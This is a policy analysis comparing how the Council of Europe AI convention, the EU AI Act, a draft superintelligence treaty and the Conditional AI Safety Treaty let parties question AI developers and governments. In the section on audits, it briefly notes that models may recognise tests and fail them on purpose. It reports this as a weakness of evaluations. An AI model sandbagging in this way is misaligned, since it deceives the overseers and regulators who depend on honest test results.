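The US-China channel has no public deadline for answering a request and no agreed step if one goes unanswered. Four longer texts on AI specify more of these details. One is a Council of Europe treaty awaiting ratification, and another is the European Union's AI Act, which allows the EU to fine companies. The other two are private proposals. One appeared online alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The other is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed the same year.

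| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act | Article X of the book's draft treaty | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Open for signature since 2024, not in force | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 | Private proposal | Private proposal |
| Who asks | Any party | The European Commission | A council of 15 states | Auditors, under a network of AI safety institutes |
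| Who answers | Other parties' governments | Companies that provide AI models | Governments, including those outside the treaty | Developers above a computing threshold |
| Deadline | Two years for a first report, none for a question | Set in each formal request | None for an answer, 24 hours for access to a site | Tied to the audits |
| Escalation step | Negotiation or a conference | A fine, or an evaluation of the model | An inspection | A pause in development if the risk is unacceptable |

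### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations.

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed, but China has not. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed only one ratification, by the European Union on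 15 May.

Each party will have to report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports describe what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. A government could therefore submit a complete report about its laws and agencies without mentioning any AI model.

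A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, expected the reporting duty and peer pressure to "foster advances over time". Creamer and Simmons's findings on human rights reviews give this some support, but independent experts conduct those reviews. Government representatives may be gentler with one another, since their own governments must also report.

Much will depend on the Conference's rules of procedure, which it must adopt within a year of the convention taking effect. The rules could, for example, let the Conference send governments specific questions in advance or invite shadow reports from outside groups. The convention already allows public hearings. But the Conference has to adopt the rules by consensus, so a single government could block rules that would make the reports more specific.

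Article 25 covers questions between governments. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is legally binding, but "as appropriate" lets each government judge when it applies. The article has no deadline, standard form or confidentiality rule.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

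However, the research exemption does not affect the exchange of information. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that parties should share information about risks that arise in research. A government could therefore ask about an unreleased model even if the convention's other duties do not cover the model's development.

### Could a party ask about a frontier model?

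Suppose Britain and Norway have both ratified the treaty, and Norwegian officials hear that a London company's unreleased model can break into hospital networks. Such an attack could threaten patients' lives, so Norway could reasonably ask Britain about the model under Article 25.

Britain could answer that sharing the information was not appropriate or that the matter concerned national security. Even if it wanted to share the information, it might not have it. The convention requires each party to address risks from private companies, but lets it choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU will use the AI Act. The explanatory report also accepts voluntary measures, so a government could meet its obligations and still have no power to make a company answer.

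If Britain did not reply, Norway could propose negotiations or wait for the Conference to meet, but it could not call a meeting by itself. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asks. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention.

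Any party to the convention could ask about a frontier model, but it could not insist on an answer. No party can use the convention to ask yet, because it isn't in force. Once it is, parties still couldn't use it to question the home governments of most frontier developers unless the United States ratified it and China joined. The explanatory report encourages parties to invite signatories that have not ratified to share information, so the United States could be invited, but it would have no duty to accept.

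Even on an optimistic schedule, the convention could take until 2029 to produce useful answers. If four more signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratified it by the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. The Conference would then have until April 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first reports would be due by April 2029. By comparison, the British government received answers from seven companies in about two months.

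Many governments would also have little to exchange. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. At most seven of them (fewer than 30 percent) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. It could have missed secret arrangements, but these are unlikely to help a foreign ministry that doesn't know whom to contact.

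### The AI Act's two stages

The AI Act lets the European Commission directly question providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The rules are stricter for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the technical documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request. Before the Commission sends one, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 91 sets no deadline for this dialogue and does not prescribe its form.

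The formal request is much stricter. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines. If the answer is insufficient, the Commission may evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

A provider that ignores a formal request, or that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

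The AI Act exempts military, defence and national security purposes. It also generally excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission can ask how a company tested a model that it later released, but it may have no right to ask about a model that the company never releases. The convention's duty is weaker than the Act's, but it may therefore reach further on unreleased models.

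### Does the dialogue depend on the fine?

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the threat makes providers more forthcoming in the dialogue. Every company answered the British request of 2023 without any fine, so a penalty is not necessary to get a reply. But the companies were describing their policies, whereas the Commission can ask for the test results behind them.

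A provider also has a self-interested reason to talk early, because it can explain what records it holds and perhaps persuade the AI Office to ask a narrower question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a candid answer in the dialogue costs a provider €20 million in staff time and lost secrets, while a formal request costs €35 million because the questions are broader and lawyers check every line. A provider that stays silent in the dialogue pays nothing unless a formal request follows, so silence is cheaper on average only if the chance of a formal request is below 57 percent. If talking did less to narrow the questions and a candid answer cost €30 million, silence would be cheaper whenever that chance was below 86 percent.

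In this example, the provider answers the formal request because of the fine. But however large the fine, the dialogue works only if the AI Office usually follows up a poor answer with a formal request. If the office had too few staff to send formal requests, its dialogues would soon become less informative too.

The threat of fines could also make providers more guarded, because the Commission both asks the questions and imposes the fines. The threat of a dispute can have the same effect at the WTO. The Act partly addresses this when a dialogue concerns measures against a systemic risk. The provider can then offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This gives the provider a reason to discuss a problem before the Commission finds it.

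Outsiders will struggle to judge any of this, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission could still publish how many dialogues it held, how long they took and how many ended in a formal request. If almost none did, providers may have been answering well, or the AI Office may not have been pressing them. An independent review of a few closed cases would help show which explanation was right.

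The confidentiality rules also allow the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that protects it. If Norway or Britain asked the EU about a model under the convention, the Commission might know the answer but be unable to send it. Parties could sign such arrangements before the convention takes effect, so that they are in place when the first serious question arrives.

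### Questions backed by inspection

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence. Its drafters say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of their figures are guesses. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. A new international agency would supervise smaller runs.

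*Article X* covers suspected violations. A party may ask the agency to inspect a site, or the agency may find grounds for suspicion itself. The agency's executive council can then request more information from any government, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Article X sets no deadline for answering a request. If the council approves an inspection, the country concerned has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles.

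A deadline matters less for this request than for the Vienna Document's, because the council can proceed to an inspection whenever it decides it has waited long enough. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member has a veto. Eight votes are enough to approve an inspection, so a suspected state could not block one alone, though it can under the consensus rule of the Biological Weapons Convention. It could still cause delay by objecting to the inspectors, since both the inspected party and the party that called for the inspection must approve them. To prevent this, the draft would have the agency prepare lists of approved inspectors in advance.

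An AI project may leave no trace abroad comparable to a radioactive cloud, so the draft relies partly on whistleblowers. A tip from an engineer could let the council ask about a particular building. Parties would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations would be void. These protections are much stronger than those in the International Health Regulations.

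The council may also question governments that have not joined, but it has no power to inspect their territory. The draft bars them from owning, without supervision, AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. It also provides for "Protective Actions", so such a government might answer for fear of what the parties would do next. A state that had rejected the treaty would probably see the request more as an ultimatum than as an invitation to explain itself.

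Article IV of the draft contains a more ordinary request, which may be easier to copy. Governments would have to report training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance and hand over the training code. The agency could ask for further documents and refuse permission if it did not get enough access to the data, so failing to answer could prevent a party from training its model. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend that period. The agency would keep the details from other governments unless it found a violation.

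This draft combines very deep restrictions with strong enforcement, which is consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Its weakness is that governments would have to accept both at once, and none has adopted it.

### Audits in place of questions

Scholefield and colleagues would allow development above a computing threshold only under close supervision. Auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it considered the risk unacceptable. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada already had such institutes or similar bodies when the proposal appeared.

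An auditor still has to ask for documents but, unlike the OECD, can check them against the model itself. A security audit could also check whether a company protects its model weights properly without publishing details that a thief could use.

The audits would be only as reliable as the tests they use. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not necessarily make it dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. A network that paused development every time a model passed such a test would soon lose support. Failing a test has also become weaker evidence of safety, because models have become better at recognising tests and may fail on purpose.

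One response is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Under that rule, an unanswered question would delay the developer rather than the regulator. The rule would also delay a careful developer if nobody yet knew how to prove its model safe.

Governments would also have to agree where supervision starts. The proposals in the review set their first thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments would then have to decide which country's institute audits which developers. An American developer might accept an American auditor but object if the findings went to every member of the network. If China were not a member, Chinese developers would have little reason to let the network's auditors in.

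### Does soft law lead to binding rules or replace them?

Soft law, meaning agreed rules that are not legally binding, has dominated AI policy so far. Hoxtell cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, most of them non-binding. Supporters of starting with soft law argue that it lets governments agree sooner, include more countries and learn what works before they write it into law.

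The argument about speed is largely correct. The first company reports came 23 months after the G7 launched the Hiroshima process. The EU needed more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to having the power to fine model providers. The Council of Europe set up its first committee on an AI treaty in 2019 and still has no convention in force. But some of the treaty's delay came from the AI Act, another binding text. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the treaty negotiations in 2022 until EU governments had given them a mandate that fitted the Act.

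Soft law also reaches more countries. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics applies to its 194 members, while the convention has 21 signatories and one ratification, by Norway. During the negotiations, the United States refused binding rules for private companies in general, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, and the EU eventually gave way. All four countries have signed, but none had ratified two years after the convention opened for signature. The concession may have won signatures, but Norway still has no other party it could question under the convention.

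The evidence on learning is mixed. The convention took its definition of AI from the OECD, and its negotiators took the Hiroshima code of conduct into account, so the voluntary texts saved work. But companies also used those texts to argue for limits on the convention, which they wanted to match the OECD's principles and avoid new burdens. By July 2023 they could see that it would create few new burdens, and far fewer of their representatives came to the later meetings.

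In a consultation before the negotiations, some respondents argued that self-regulation could take the place of binding rules. Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that the convention could become a declaration of principles. Their warning was reasonable, since a party may use voluntary measures to meet its legal duty regarding private companies. A government could therefore ratify the treaty without placing new legal obligations on companies.

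Hoxtell describes the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, but once the effects are clear, people and companies depend on it and change is difficult. A period of voluntary exchange helps regulators learn about the effects, but the delay also lets this dependence grow.

In older regimes, states became legally required after SARS to answer WHO's questions about outbreaks, but the yearly declarations on biological weapons are still voluntary after almost forty years. The shock of SARS probably explains why the WHO requests became binding, and such a shock cannot be planned.

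Voluntary exchange seems less likely to displace binding rules when the same text also provides for a stronger measure. The AI Office can follow its dialogue with a formal request without new negotiations between governments, and Article X would likewise let the council move from a question to an inspection. Under the convention, however, a party that receives no answer can only continue talking.

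The parties could strengthen the convention later, but an amendment takes effect only after all of them accept it. This makes starting broad and adding detail later difficult, because every new member is another government that can refuse. If each party independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a deadline for answers, the chance that all would accept it would be 59 percent with five parties and 11 percent with 21. Governments that want a deadline should therefore propose it early, or negotiate a supplementary agreement among those willing to answer.
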